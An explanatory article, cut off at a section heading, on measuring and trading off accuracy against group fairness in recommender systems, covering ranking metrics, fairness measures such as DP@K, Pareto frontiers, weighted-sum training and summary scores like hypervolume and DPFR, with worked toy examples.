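# Accuracy and group fairness in recommender systems: one adjustable model or a separate model for each setting

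## What do accuracy and group fairness mean in a recommender?

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each user, such as films, songs, products or job adverts, from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. It learns from records of what people have watched, bought or clicked. Some people leave far more records than others, and a few products get most of the attention. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, separated the most active 5% of shoppers in three Amazon datasets from the other 95%. All four standard recommenders they tested were much more accurate for the active 5%.

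Group fairness is the aim of treating groups equally by some stated measure. A recommender trained with that aim usually predicts tastes a little less accurately, and its designers set the balance between accuracy and fairness with a number called the trade-off parameter. Designers who want several balances commonly train a separate model for each. Newer methods train a single model that its operator can adjust afterwards. Researchers compare the two approaches by plotting accuracy against fairness, so the results depend a good deal on which measures of each they choose.

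### How a recommender makes a list

Most recommenders in this field represent each user and each item as an embedding, a row of perhaps 64 numbers. To predict how much a user will like an item, the model multiplies the two rows entry by entry and adds up the products (the dot product). Sorting the catalogue by this score and keeping the first K items gives the user's top-K list.

In a toy example with three films and two-number embeddings, *Alien* has the embedding (1, 0), *Casablanca* (0, 1) and *Brazil* (0.6, 0.6). Ida and Jon, who make up group 0, both have (0.9, 0.1). Kim and Lou, who make up group 1, both have (0.1, 0.9). Ida's scores are 0.9 for *Alien*, 0.6 for *Brazil* and 0.1 for *Casablanca*, so with K = 2 she and Jon get *Alien* then *Brazil*. Kim and Lou get *Casablanca* then *Brazil*.

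Training finds the numbers. The usual data are clicks, views and purchases, and they contain no dislikes: a film that Ida has not watched may be one she would hate or one she has never heard of. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, pointed out that a model taught to score every unwatched film 0, and flexible enough to do so exactly, could not rank the unwatched films at all. Their remedy, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), trains on pairs. It assumes only that a user prefers an item they chose to an item they did not, and minimises

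L_rec = − Σ ln σ(ŷ_ui − ŷ_uj)

Here ŷ_ui is user u's score for item i, and the sum runs over triples in which u chose i and did not choose j. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference in scores into a probability that u prefers i to j. A triple adds 0.37 to the loss if the chosen item scores 0.8 above the other, and 1.17 if it scores 0.8 below. There are too many triples to go through in full, so training draws them at random and adjusts the embeddings slightly after each.

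LightGCN, the other standard model in the fairness experiments, uses the same loss. Before applying it, LightGCN runs several rounds of mixing, which combine each user's row with the rows of the items that user chose, and each item's row with the rows of the users who chose it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* that this matters for fairness because men and women tend to choose somewhat different films. The mixing therefore spreads information about gender through the embeddings even though gender is not an input.

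### Accuracy

To test a recommender, researchers hide some of each user's choices during training and look for them in the top-K list afterwards. Recall@K is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the list. NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also gives credit for placing them high:

DCG@K = Σ rel_r / log₂(r + 1), for ranks r = 1 to K

NDCG@K = DCG@K ÷ the DCG@K of the best possible list

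where rel_r is 1 if the item at rank r is one of the hidden ones and 0 otherwise. Averaging over users gives the model's score.

Suppose the hidden film is *Alien* for Ida, *Brazil* for Jon and *Casablanca* for both Kim and Lou. All four find their film in their lists, so Recall@2 is 1. Ida, Kim and Lou find it in first place, so each has an NDCG@2 of 1. Jon finds his in second place, so his is 1/log₂3 = 0.631. The mean is 0.908. Real scores are much lower. On MovieLens-1M, a standard set of a million film ratings, good models reach an NDCG@10 of about 0.2. Some of that shortfall comes from the test itself, which counts a film as a miss if the user never got round to it. Rendle and colleagues had to work around the same gap in the data in training.

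### Fairness between groups of users

User-side group fairness compares groups of people, by gender in most of the experiments and by activity in the work of Li and colleagues. One kind of measure compares the quality of what each group gets:

NDCG gap = the absolute difference between mean NDCG@K in group 0 and mean NDCG@K in group 1

In the toy case the means are 0.815 and 1, so the gap is 0.185, to the disadvantage of Ida and Jon.

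Another kind ignores quality and compares what is on the lists. Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in *Fair Representation Learning for Recommendation*, adapted the idea of demographic parity, which requires a system's output to be independent of group membership. For each item v they take f_G(v), the share of users in group G whose top K contains v. Then

DP@K = JSD(f_G0, f_G1)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are. It equals ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M is the average of P and Q. Lower is fairer, and 0 means that each item appears equally often in both groups. The shares sum to K, so they must be divided by K to form a distribution. The definition does not specify the base of the logarithm. With base 2, the maximum is 1.

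With the films in the order *Alien*, *Brazil*, *Casablanca*, group 0 has the distribution (½, ½, 0), group 1 has (0, ½, ½), and the average is (¼, ½, ¼). In each group, the film the other group never gets contributes ½ · log₂ 2 = ½ and *Brazil* contributes nothing, so DP@2 = ½ · ½ + ½ · ½ = 0.5.

Equal opportunity at K (EOpp@K, or EO@K in some papers) applies the same divergence to hits only. It replaces f with d_G(v), the share of users in G for whom v is both on the list and among their hidden items. Zhao and colleagues meant it to account for what people really prefer, but it does so only in part. In the toy case, group 0's hits are *Alien* and *Brazil*, and group 1's are both *Casablanca*. The distributions do not overlap, so EOpp@2 is 1, the worst possible value, although all four people got the film they wanted.

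### Fairness between groups of items

Item-side group fairness compares groups of items, or the sellers and artists behind them, by how much exposure they get. The usual worry is popularity. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Pareto Efficient Fairness-Utility Trade-off in Recommendation through Reinforcement Learning*, label the 20% of items with the most interactions popular and the other 80% long-tail, and use three related quantities:

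- Exposure share of a group: the list slots its items fill ÷ all list slots.
- Popularity rate: the exposure share of the popular group.
- KL divergence: Σ s_g log(s_g / c_g), where s_g is group g's exposure share and c_g its share of the catalogue.

On a smaller MovieLens set, one graph-based recommender in their comparison filled every slot with popular films. Its popularity rate was 100% and its KL divergence log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32, which they print as 232%. (Their formula has a natural logarithm, which would give 1.61; the numbers in their results fit base 2.)

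Popularity rate and KL divergence can disagree about which lists are fairer. KL is zero when the lists match the catalogue, here at a popularity rate of 20%, and rises as the rate moves above or below that. On a set of product reviews, the model of Ge and colleagues at its most fairness-heavy setting had a popularity rate of 19.5% and a KL of 0.010% in its top-10 lists, compared with 16.8% and 0.484% in its top-20 lists. The longer lists are fairer by popularity rate but less fair by KL. Choosing between the two metrics therefore involves an implicit value judgment about whether a long-tail group can have too much exposure.

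### Fairer lists and their price

The four film-watchers' lists have a DP@2 of 0.5. If Jon gets *Casablanca* instead of *Alien*, and Lou gets *Alien* instead of *Casablanca*, each group gets *Alien* once, *Brazil* twice and *Casablanca* once, and DP@2 falls to 0. But Lou loses the film he wanted, and mean NDCG@2 falls from 0.908 to 0.658. Making only one of the swaps gives two more possible sets of lists.

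| Lists | Mean NDCG@2 (higher is better) | DP@2 (lower is better) | NDCG gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.500 | 0.185 |
| Jon's swap only | 0.908 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| Lou's swap only | 0.658 | 0.156 | 0.315 |
| Both swaps | 0.658 | 0 | 0.315 |

Under the standard definition, given in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025), one pair of scores dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. With fairness measured by DP@2, Jon's swap dominates the original lists because it is fairer and, since *Alien* was not the film Jon wanted, equally accurate. It also dominates Lou's swap, which is equally fair but less accurate. Making both swaps is fairer than making only Jon's but less accurate, so neither of these options dominates the other. Their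 scores form the frontier, or Pareto frontier, which is the set of pairs that no available option dominates.

The frontier depends on which options are available. Placing *Brazil* above *Casablanca* on Jon's new list raises mean NDCG@2 to 1 but leaves DP@2 at 0.156, because DP@K ignores order. This fifth option dominates Jon's original swap, which is therefore no longer on the frontier. The same thing happens with real models. On MovieLens-1M, Zhao and colleagues report an NDCG@10 of 0.1943 and a DP@10 of 0.2854 for plain BPR. An older fairness method scored 0.1900 and 0.1684, so neither dominates the other. Their own method, FairMI, scored 0.2022 and 0.1381 and dominates both.

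FairMI's fairness term still lowers accuracy, but other additions to the model raise it. When Zhao and colleagues removed the part that strips out information about gender, NDCG@10 rose slightly, to 0.2031, and DP@10 worsened to 0.1757. The right comparison is with the same model without its fairness term, which shows a small trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

### One objective with a weight in it

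To make a model fairer during training, designers add a second loss to the first:

L = L_rec + λ · L_fair

L_fair is large when the groups fare differently, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. At λ = 0, the model trains for accuracy alone. When λ is positive, training can increase the recommendation loss by one unit if doing so lowers the fairness loss by more than 1/λ units.

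The four sets of lists in the table illustrate this, with 1 − NDCG@2 standing in for L_rec and DP@2 for L_fair. Jon's swap has the lowest total for any λ between 0 and about 1.6, and both swaps together have the lowest total above that. The two dominated options never have the lowest total when λ is above 0, so the weight picks a point on the frontier. The chosen point changes in jumps, however. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.5 changes nothing, while raising it from 1.5 to 1.7 takes the groups from fairly similar lists to identical ones. A real model has far more options and changes more smoothly, but equal increases in λ still need not produce equal gains in fairness.

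λ is also hard to interpret because L_fair is usually a stand-in for DP@K. DP@K changes only when an item enters or leaves a list, but training by small adjustments needs a quantity that responds to small changes in scores. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) describes a direct stand-in, the difference between the average predicted ratings of the two groups. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026) presents Cofair, a recommender with adjustable fairness levels that uses an adversary instead. The adversary is a second network trained to predict each user's gender from the embedding, and the recommender is trained to make those predictions fail.

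Each stand-in has its own scale, and λ inherits it. Xu and colleagues searched for the weight of their main fairness term between 10 and 50, Chen and colleagues for their starting weight between 0 and 1. Ge and colleagues instead put a weight ω on accuracy and 1 − ω on fairness. That is the same balance as λ = (1 − ω)/ω and runs the opposite way, so their ω = 0.1 is a λ of 9. (BPR's own formula contains yet another λ, which keeps the embeddings from growing too large and has nothing to do with fairness.)

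### One word, many quantities

The average-rating difference just mentioned is also called demographic parity, but it differs from DP@K. In the toy case, every user's three scores average 0.533, so the average-rating difference between the groups is 0, while DP@2 is 0.5. The lists are therefore perfectly fair under the first definition but not the second. Chen and colleagues use both definitions in one paper. They prove a bound on the difference in predicted scores, then report DP@10, which is measured on lists, in their experiments.

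Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, measure fairness mainly by how well an attacker can guess users' gender, on a scale where 0.5 is pure guessing. Their method lowered this score from 0.716 to 0.597 on MovieLens-1M. Rampisela and colleagues instead measure whether individual items get equal exposure, without using groups. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) reports that more than 30 fairness metrics are in use for recommenders, some of them proposed without any analysis of their limits.

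These scores differ in range and sensitivity, so a 0.12 under one formula can't be compared with a 0.2 under another. The last two columns of the table show a worse problem. Making both swaps brings DP@2 to its ideal value but widens the NDCG gap from 0.185 to 0.315, so the same change improves fairness by one user-side measure and worsens it by the other. The group averages also hide the fact that Kim's list is now perfect and Lou's is useless. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) compared nine user-side measures for groups and for individuals and found that the group measures often hid unfairness within the groups.

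Results can be compared when studies use the same formula, dataset and K. For example, Xu and colleagues adopted the set-up of Zhao and colleagues, and both report a DP@10 of 0.2860 for plain LightGCN on the same Last.fm music data.

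## What shape does the accuracy-fairness frontier have, and how is it measured?

The price of fairness is the accuracy that an operator gives up for one more unit of fairness. It is the slope of the frontier on a chart of accuracy against fairness. For the four film-watchers, it was zero for Jon's swap and then 1.6 units of NDCG per unit of DP@2 for Lou's.

On a smoothly curved frontier, an operator who picks the model with the highest NDCG − λ·gap reduces the gap until any further reduction would lower NDCG by more than λ per unit of gap. Where this rate of loss rises steeply, a large increase in λ reduces the gap only slightly, but where the frontier is nearly straight, a tiny increase can move the choice from one end of the straight section to the other.

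### Why the first gains are often cheap

Scores from *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) show that the accuracy lost per unit of fairness gained rises as recommendations become fairer. The researchers trained a recommender called NCL on Last.fm listening records, then made its lists fairer with three re-rankers. They measured unfairness by the Gini index of exposure, which is 0 when all items appear equally often and 1 when a single item gets all the exposure. The last column gives the accuracy lost at each step, measured by NDCG, divided by the drop in Gini.

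| Lists | NDCG@10 | Gini index (lower is fairer) | NDCG lost per unit of Gini, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCL as trained | 0.261 | 0.872 | – |
| Greedy Substitution | 0.252 | 0.840 | 0.28 |
| Borda Count | 0.170 | 0.748 | 0.89 |
| COMBMNZ | 0.115 | 0.728 | 2.75 |

The accuracy lost per unit of fairness gained rises nearly tenfold. The table only illustrates the pattern, because it compares three different re-rankers rather than one at three settings, and Gini compares individual items rather than groups. Still, Greedy Substitution loses little accuracy because it pairs over-exposed items with under-exposed ones, estimates how much relevance each exchange would lose, and starts with the exchanges that lose the least. NDCG also keeps the measured loss small, since a hit in tenth place counts for only 0.29 of a hit in first place. Changes at the bottom of a list therefore lower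 NDCG only slightly, but the number of such changes is limited.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics*, explain the loss of accuracy by comparing it to a sales tax. A seller passes part of the tax on to buyers, and how much depends on how readily buyers give up the product. In re-ranking, the tax is the exposure that a popular group of items loses to a group with less exposure, and the part passed on is the accuracy that users lose. By their account, taking exposure from a group that has a great deal of it reduces accuracy only a little, while taking it from a group with a moderate amount reduces accuracy more. If so, when a re-ranker takes exposure from the richest group first, each later transfer will reduce accuracy more than the one before.

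The price also depends on the fairness formula. Xu and colleagues derive a family of formulas with one parameter, t:

f = sign(1 − t) · (Σ s_g^(1−t))^(1/t)

Here s_g is group g's share of the total utility, measured by the predicted scores its items collect. Larger absolute values of t put more emphasis on the poorest groups. Two groups that split the utility 80:20 have a fairness of 1.65 out of a possible 2 as t approaches 0, and 1.80 at t = 0.5. The lists are identical in both cases, so the slope of the frontier depends on the choice of t. The proposed remedy is to plot fairness over a range of t before comparing two methods.

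### When the line is straight, or flat

The first gains in fairness often reduce accuracy only slightly, but this is not guaranteed. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) studies a platform that shows each user one item, drawn at random with probabilities the platform chooses. It scores each user by the share of their best possible utility that they get, and each item by the share of the utility it would get if everyone saw it. Its price of fairness is the fraction by which the lowest user score falls when the platform raises the lowest item score as far as possible.

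Suppose every user values one item at 0.9 and another at 0.1. If the platform shows only the first, users score 1 and the second item scores 0. The fairest policy shows each item half the time. Users then score (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ 0.9 = 0.56, so the price of fairness is 0.44. The user score falls at a constant rate as the second item is shown more often, so the frontier is a straight line. Now suppose instead that half the users have the opposite taste. Showing everyone their favourite is then best for both users and items, so fairness doesn't lower the user score.

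Greenwood and colleagues prove a more general version for many items and two types of user with opposite preferences. The trade-off is smallest when the types are equally common and grows as either comes to dominate. They also built a prototype recommender for scientific preprints and found steeper trade-offs among groups of users with similar interests. They study fairness between individuals, but the same reasoning applies to item groups. Promoting long-tail items reduces accuracy only a little if different users like different long-tail items.

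The shape of the frontier also varies between datasets for classifiers. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) estimates frontiers for several public datasets. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the difference in selection rates between groups rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%, so giving up a little accuracy at the top of the range made the rates much more equal. On the Adult census data and the COMPAS criminal-justice data, the difference rose gradually. A single fairness threshold could therefore be easy to meet on one dataset but require a large loss of accuracy on another.

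### A sweep of 100 settings

In *Aligning Performance with Contribution*, Zhang, Fang and Sun (2027) mapped the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for a recommender. Their system, CPFR, groups users by how much their data seem to help training. Its loss has two fairness terms. The term weighted by λ₁ penalises unequal accuracy within a group, and the term weighted by λ₂ penalises any group that does worse than a group that contributed less. They tried ten values of each weight, from 0 to 5, for a total of 100 settings, on the MovieLens-100K film ratings with DeepFM, a standard recommender.

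NDCG@10 was highest, at 0.3444, with λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0. High weights, up to 500 times larger, lowered it by only about 5–10%, to between 0.31 and 0.33.

The accuracy loss at high fairness weights is also about the size of the noise. In the paper's main comparison, DeepFM without any fairness term averaged 0.3355 over five runs, with a spread of 0.0233. The best of 100 noisy scores is probably high by chance, and the loss is only about 3–8% when measured from 0.3355.

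Zhang and colleagues say the sweep confirms that neither kind of fairness can improve without a loss of accuracy, which is true of every frontier by definition. It matters more whether a model trained for accuracy alone was already on the frontier, and some of their other results suggest that a fairer model can be nearly as accurate. On the larger MovieLens-1M, with a recommender called NCF, both fairness measures improved while NDCG@10 fell from 0.3949 to 0.3932, a change well within the spread between runs.

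Their idea of fairness also differs from equal treatment of groups. The alignment score is better when a system serves high-contributing groups at least as well as low-contributing ones. A system with a better score can therefore have a wider gap between active and inactive users, which is the gap Li and colleagues objected to in the Amazon data.

### Models that no weight selects

A sweep over λ can miss part of the frontier altogether. Suppose an operator has three models, with these (invented) scores:

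| Model | NDCG | Gap | NDCG − λ·gap at λ = 0.05 | at λ = 0.16 | at λ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.385 | 0.352 | 0.310 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.360 | 0.338 | 0.310 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.358 | 0.352 | 0.345 |

None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. But no value of λ selects B, because A beats B whenever λ is below 0.30 and C beats B whenever λ is above 0.067. At λ = 0.16, A and C tie, and both beat B.

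All points with the same value of NDCG − λ·gap lie on a straight line, and choosing the highest value amounts to sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available point. That point is always on the outer bulge of the frontier. The straight line from A to C passes through an NDCG of 0.384 at a gap of 0.20, and B, with an NDCG of 0.37 at the same gap, lies in a dent below it. The NDCG lost per unit of gap removed falls along this frontier instead of rising, from 0.30 between A and B to 0.067 between B and C, so the frontier is not convex. A weighted sum skips points in such a dent, however finely the operator varies λ.

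An operator can find model B by asking for the smallest gap among models with an NDCG of at least 0.365, even though no weighting of accuracy against the gap selects it. Taufiq and colleagues define their frontier the same way, as the smallest unfairness achievable at each level of accuracy.

An operator can also get round the problem by mixing models. Serving A to a random 60% of users and C to the other 40% gives an average NDCG of 0.384 and a gap of 0.20, which is better than B on both measures, provided the same group is behind under both models. Greenwood and colleagues, whose platform already recommends at random, expect limits and penalties to behave alike, and mixing makes this reasonable in their setting. An operator who must run a single model for everyone can't assume this.

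### Can accuracy and fairness rise together?

Models on the frontier can gain fairness only by losing accuracy, but a model inside it can improve on both. For example, the robustness study by Rampisela and colleagues tested a simple nearest-neighbour recommender on QK-video, a dataset of shared videos. Re-ranking its results with Borda Count raised NDCG@10 from 0.009 to 0.011 and lowered the Gini index from 0.472 to 0.235, making exposure more equal. But this was a weak model with plenty of room to improve. The most accurate recommender on the same data reached an NDCG@10 of 0.038, with very unequal exposure (a Gini index of 0.966). Across all six of the study's datasets, the best model for relevance was never the best for fairness.

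An accuracy gap between user groups can close because the worse-served group gains accuracy or because the better-served group loses it. Suppose 60% of users get an NDCG of 0.42 and the other 40% get 0.30, for a mean of 0.372 and a gap of 0.12. Raising the worse-served group to 0.36 halves the gap and lifts the mean to 0.396. Lowering the better-served group to 0.36 also halves the gap, but reduces the mean to 0.336. If a group fares badly because training has given it too little weight, fairness training may be able to raise its accuracy. If the group has too few records to learn from, lowering the other group's accuracy may be the only way to close the gap. Because the gap alone does not distinguish these cases, a frontier plotted against it should also report each group's accuracy.

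The test data can also make fairness seem to reduce accuracy more than it does. A recommended film counts as a miss if the user never got around to watching it, and because people choose mostly from what a site shows them, this penalizes obscure films more than popular ones.

How researchers split the data also matters. Rampisela and colleagues split QK-video and Jester, a set of joke ratings, at random because the records had no dates. The test sets were diverse, and the typical user had six or fewer hidden items to find. The ideal lists for these tests scored close to perfect on fairness and on most measures of relevance at the same time. This is partly because of how NDCG works. Once a user's six hidden items fill the first six places, the score is already 1, and any items can fill the other four places without lowering it, even though a real user looks at those places too.

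Recent evidence suggests that strong recommenders usually lose accuracy when they make large gains in fairness, while weak or lopsided ones can often become somewhat fairer without losing accuracy.

### Three summary numbers

Researchers compare methods that each produce a set of models by reducing each set to a few numbers. In *RecSoup*, a method for merging the weights of trained models, Jia, Xie and Zhang (2026) use three such numbers.

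Hypervolume is the area of the accuracy-fairness plane that the set dominates, measured from a reference point that is worse than all of them. Take models A, B and C again and put the reference at an NDCG of 0.30 and a gap of 0.40. Each model dominates the rectangle between itself and the reference. A's rectangle is 0.10 by 0.10, B's is 0.07 by 0.20 and C's is 0.06 by 0.35. They overlap, so the combined area is

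0.10 × 0.10 + 0.07 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.15 = 0.026

The count of undominated points (RecSoup's "length of Pareto front") is 3 for this set.

The controllability score is the share of all pairs of settings whose results differ in the direction their weights imply. If one setting gives more weight to fairness and less to accuracy than another, its measured fairness should be better and its measured accuracy lower. When A, B and C come from settings with rising fairness weights, all three pairs meet this condition and the score is 1. If the middle setting had instead produced an NDCG of 0.355, it would have been less accurate than C despite giving more weight to accuracy, and the score would drop to 2/3.

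Each number misses a different problem, as two more invented sets show. In the first, the control is broken and every setting returns C. In the second, three settings return (0.400, 0.300), (0.399, 0.299) and (0.398, 0.298), all nearly the same as A.

| Set | Hypervolume | Undominated points | Controllability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.0260 | 3 | 1 |
| C at every setting | 0.0210 | 1 | 0 |
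| Three near-copies of A | 0.0102 | 3 | 1 |

The broken control keeps 81% of the hypervolume even though it gives the operator no choice. The near-copies score perfectly on count and controllability, although the operator would hardly notice a difference when moving the control. A perfect controllability score also does not require even steps, so almost all of a system's fairness gain could come in one small part of the control's range.

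Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. With the reference at an NDCG of 0.30, C alone covers a larger area than A alone (0.021 against 0.010). Moving the reference to 0.35 reverses the order, with 0.0035 for C and 0.005 for A. Hypervolumes from two papers are comparable only if both used the same reference point and scaled their axes the same way.

On Amazon's grocery data, with the GRU4Rec recommender, RecSoup produced 11 undominated points from 11 settings and had a perfect controllability score of 1. But its hypervolume was 0.33, against 0.70 for separate models, so the trade-offs it offered were worse overall.

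In the one experiment where Jia and colleagues traded accuracy against the NDCG gap between men and women, on MovieLens-1M, the best method depended on the measure. RecSoup had the largest hypervolume, 0.427, but the lowest controllability score, 0.673, which means that about one pair of settings in three did not move as requested. CMR, which generates its settings with a hypernetwork, had the highest controllability score, 0.836, but a hypervolume of only 0.264. RecSoup's controllability score on the same data was 0.909 when it traded accuracy against diversity. The gender gap may be harder to control because it is a small difference between two averages, so chance can easily reorder neighbouring settings.

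### Distance to a frontier built from the answers

Hypervolume compares sets of models, but it does not show how much better any model could be. One alternative is a joint measure that combines fairness and relevance into one score. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* tested nine joint measures that assess fairness for individual items. Nearly all barely responded when relevance and fairness both improved, and most compressed their scores into the low end of the range, which made very unfair lists look almost perfectly fair.

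Rampisela and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2025, the distance to the Pareto frontier (DPFR). They build the frontier from the test data, without training any model:

1. Give each user the best possible list, made of the items that the test set shows they chose. Fill any spare places with the items that have had the least exposure so far.
2. Find the item that appears on the most lists. Replace it on one list with an item that no list contains or, failing that, with the least exposed one. Start with users who have the popular item at the bottom.
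3. Record relevance and fairness after each replacement, and stop when no item appears more than ⌈km/n⌉ times, where k is the list length, m the number of users and n the number of items. For 1,859 users and 2,823 items, as in their Last.fm data, and lists of ten, the limit is 7.

The recorded pairs form the frontier. A parameter α sets a target on it, where α = 0 is the end with the highest relevance, α = 1 is the end with the highest fairness, and α = 0.5 is the point halfway along the frontier's length. A model's score is its straight-line distance from the target, so lower is better.

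Suppose the target has a relevance of 0.9 and a fairness of 0.8. Model P scores 0.30 on relevance and 0.70 on fairness, while model Q scores 0.50 and 0.45. P has the better average, 0.50 against 0.475. But P's distance from the target is √(0.6² + 0.1²) = 0.61 and Q's is √(0.4² + 0.35²) = 0.53. Q is closer because squaring makes P's one large shortfall count for more than Q's two moderate ones.

In one of its tests of this shortcut method, the October 2026 robustness study compared the results with the true frontier, which can be found only by trying every possible set of lists. That is infeasible at full scale, since Jester's 100 jokes allow about 17 trillion ways to choose ten for a single user. The study therefore used 100 small samples from each dataset, each with two to five users, four or five items and lists of three. The shortcut matched the true frontier exactly in at least 93% of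 samples for every dataset, and most misses were small.

When used to pick the best of 16 real combinations of recommender and re-ranker, DPFR and a plain average of relevance and fairness disagreed 29% of the time overall, from never on an Amazon beauty dataset to 58% on Last.fm. For artificial recommendations with relevance ranging from zero to the maximum, they disagreed 74% of the time. The average depends more on whichever score varies more between models, usually fairness.

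These disagreements count against the average only if one already accepts DPFR as the yardstick, and they depend on the choice of distance. The researchers show that if DPFR adds up the two shortfalls without squaring them, it ranks models exactly as the average does. As separate evidence, they compare both methods with simple counts of relevant and of distinct items on the lists. The average was more closely tied to those counts in four of the six datasets, which they read as a sign that it is more easily pulled to one side.

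Fairness still affects the distance when the weight α is 0, though less. The later study makes this correction to the 2025 paper, which described α = 0 as counting relevance only. On QK-video, Jester and the beauty data, changing α barely altered how DPFR's ranking compared with those of the other measures. Either the frontier was so short that its two ends nearly coincided, or the models were so similar in relevance that fairness decided their order.

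These tests do not address another limitation of DPFR, which is that its frontier is achievable only for someone who already knows what every user will choose. On QK-video the best model had an NDCG@10 of 0.038, while the ideal lists came close to 1, so nearly all of the model's distance from the frontier in relevance was ordinary prediction error. DPFR is useful for ranking models against a common target, but it does not estimate how much fairness a trained recommender could gain for a given loss of accuracy.

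It also covers only individual items and does not automatically extend to groups. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) found that lists very fair to groups could be very unfair to individuals.

### How much of a curve is noise?

A frontier measured on a test set is an estimate, and a different test set would give a different curve. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated a single model that can be adjusted along the whole trade-off (a later section explains how they train it) on two different splits of the COMPAS data. One curve looked clearly worse than the other for accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66. Because the same model produced both curves, a similar gap between the curves of two competing methods doesn't by itself show that one method is better.

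Their remedy is a confidence interval around the frontier. They set aside a calibration set that the model has not seen and bound the model's true accuracy and true unfairness from it. One of the bounds they use is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any average of n independent scores between 0 and 1. With 95% probability the true mean lies within

δ = √(ln 40 / 2n)

of the measured one. For 1,000 people δ is 0.043, and for 10,000 it is 0.014.

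Suppose the model at some setting is almost certainly at least 80% accurate and almost certainly has a group gap of at most 0.10. The smallest gap achievable at 80% accuracy is then almost certainly no more than 0.10, because this model already achieves that, so 0.10 is the upper edge of the interval. This holds even if the model is badly trained, though the interval will then be wide.

The lower edge is harder to set because a better model might exist that no one has trained. Taufiq and colleagues train a couple of ordinary models at random settings and check whether any of them beats the adjustable one. If so, they lower the edge until it lies below those models too, which they had to do for 2 of 12 curves. This check does not prove that the lower edge is correct, although they do prove that the adjustable model's shortfall should shrink as the training data grow.

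A result above the interval is worse than it needs to be, by more than chance can explain. A result inside it may be as good as any, and a result below it is unlikely to be real. An older method that trains against an adversary had 45% of its results above the interval. Separately trained models with a simple penalty had 2% above it and 98% inside.

These results are for classifiers, but the same bound applies to NDCG because it is also an average of scores between 0 and 1. MovieLens-100K has 943 users, which gives a δ of 0.044. The whole drop in the sweep of 100 settings was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.034. Hoeffding's bound is cautious, and comparing two models on the same users cancels some of the noise, so the drop may well be real. But small differences between neighbouring settings carry little information.

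DP@K needs more care because it is not an average over users. Two groups with identical tastes would still get slightly different lists by chance, so a small sample tends to make DP@K look worse than it is. Bootstrapping, which Taufiq and colleagues also use, resamples the users at random many times and recomputes the curve each time to show how much it varies.

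## How do separately trained models trace the frontier?

Fixed-penalty training keeps λ, the weight on the fairness loss, constant throughout. One run gives one model, which is one point on the chart, so researchers get a curve by repeating the run:

1. They choose a grid of values for λ, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. The values usually grow by factors, because nobody knows the right scale in advance.
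2. For each value, they train a new model from scratch to minimise L_rec + λ · L_fair.
3. They measure the accuracy and fairness of every model on held-out data.
4. They discard the dominated models and plot the rest.

Careful researchers use one held-out set to decide which models to discard and another to plot the rest, because otherwise a model can be kept by luck. A finer grid of λ values fills in the curve, but no λ reaches a point where the curve dents inward. The designer also has to choose the fairness loss, L_fair.

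### A penalty on a fairness measure

The most direct approach is to add a measure of unfairness to the loss. The survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) traces this approach to work from 2012 onwards by Kamishima and colleagues, who aimed for equal predicted ratings across groups.

Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, objected that groups may have different tastes, in which case equal predictions would be wrong for both. They compared prediction errors instead. Their value unfairness is the absolute difference between the two groups' average errors (predicted minus actual rating) on each item, averaged over items. If a model rates a course 0.5 too low for women and 0.5 too high for men, the course contributes 1. Their absolute unfairness compares only the sizes of these average errors, so the same course contributes 0.

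Yao and Huang added each unfairness measure to the loss without a weight, which amounts to λ = 1. On part of MovieLens-1M, the penalty on value unfairness lowered it by only 5%, from 0.234 to 0.223. A penalty on the difference between the groups' average predictions lowered that difference by 72%, from 0.036 to 0.010. Prediction error hardly changed in either case. On simulated course ratings, in which women had rated few science courses, the value penalty also cut prediction error from 0.317 to 0.130. Yao and Huang scored those predictions against the students' true preferences, so correcting the skew made the model more accurate as well as fairer.

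A penalty based on ranks, such as one based on DP@K, needs a smooth approximation. *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses an approximate rank. An item's true rank is 1 plus the number of items that outscore it, and the approximation replaces each yes-or-no comparison with σ of the difference in scores. Ida's three films, which rank 1, 2 and 3, get smooth ranks of 1.74, 1.95 and 2.31. The order stays the same, and a small change in any score now changes the penalty.

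### An adversary that predicts the group

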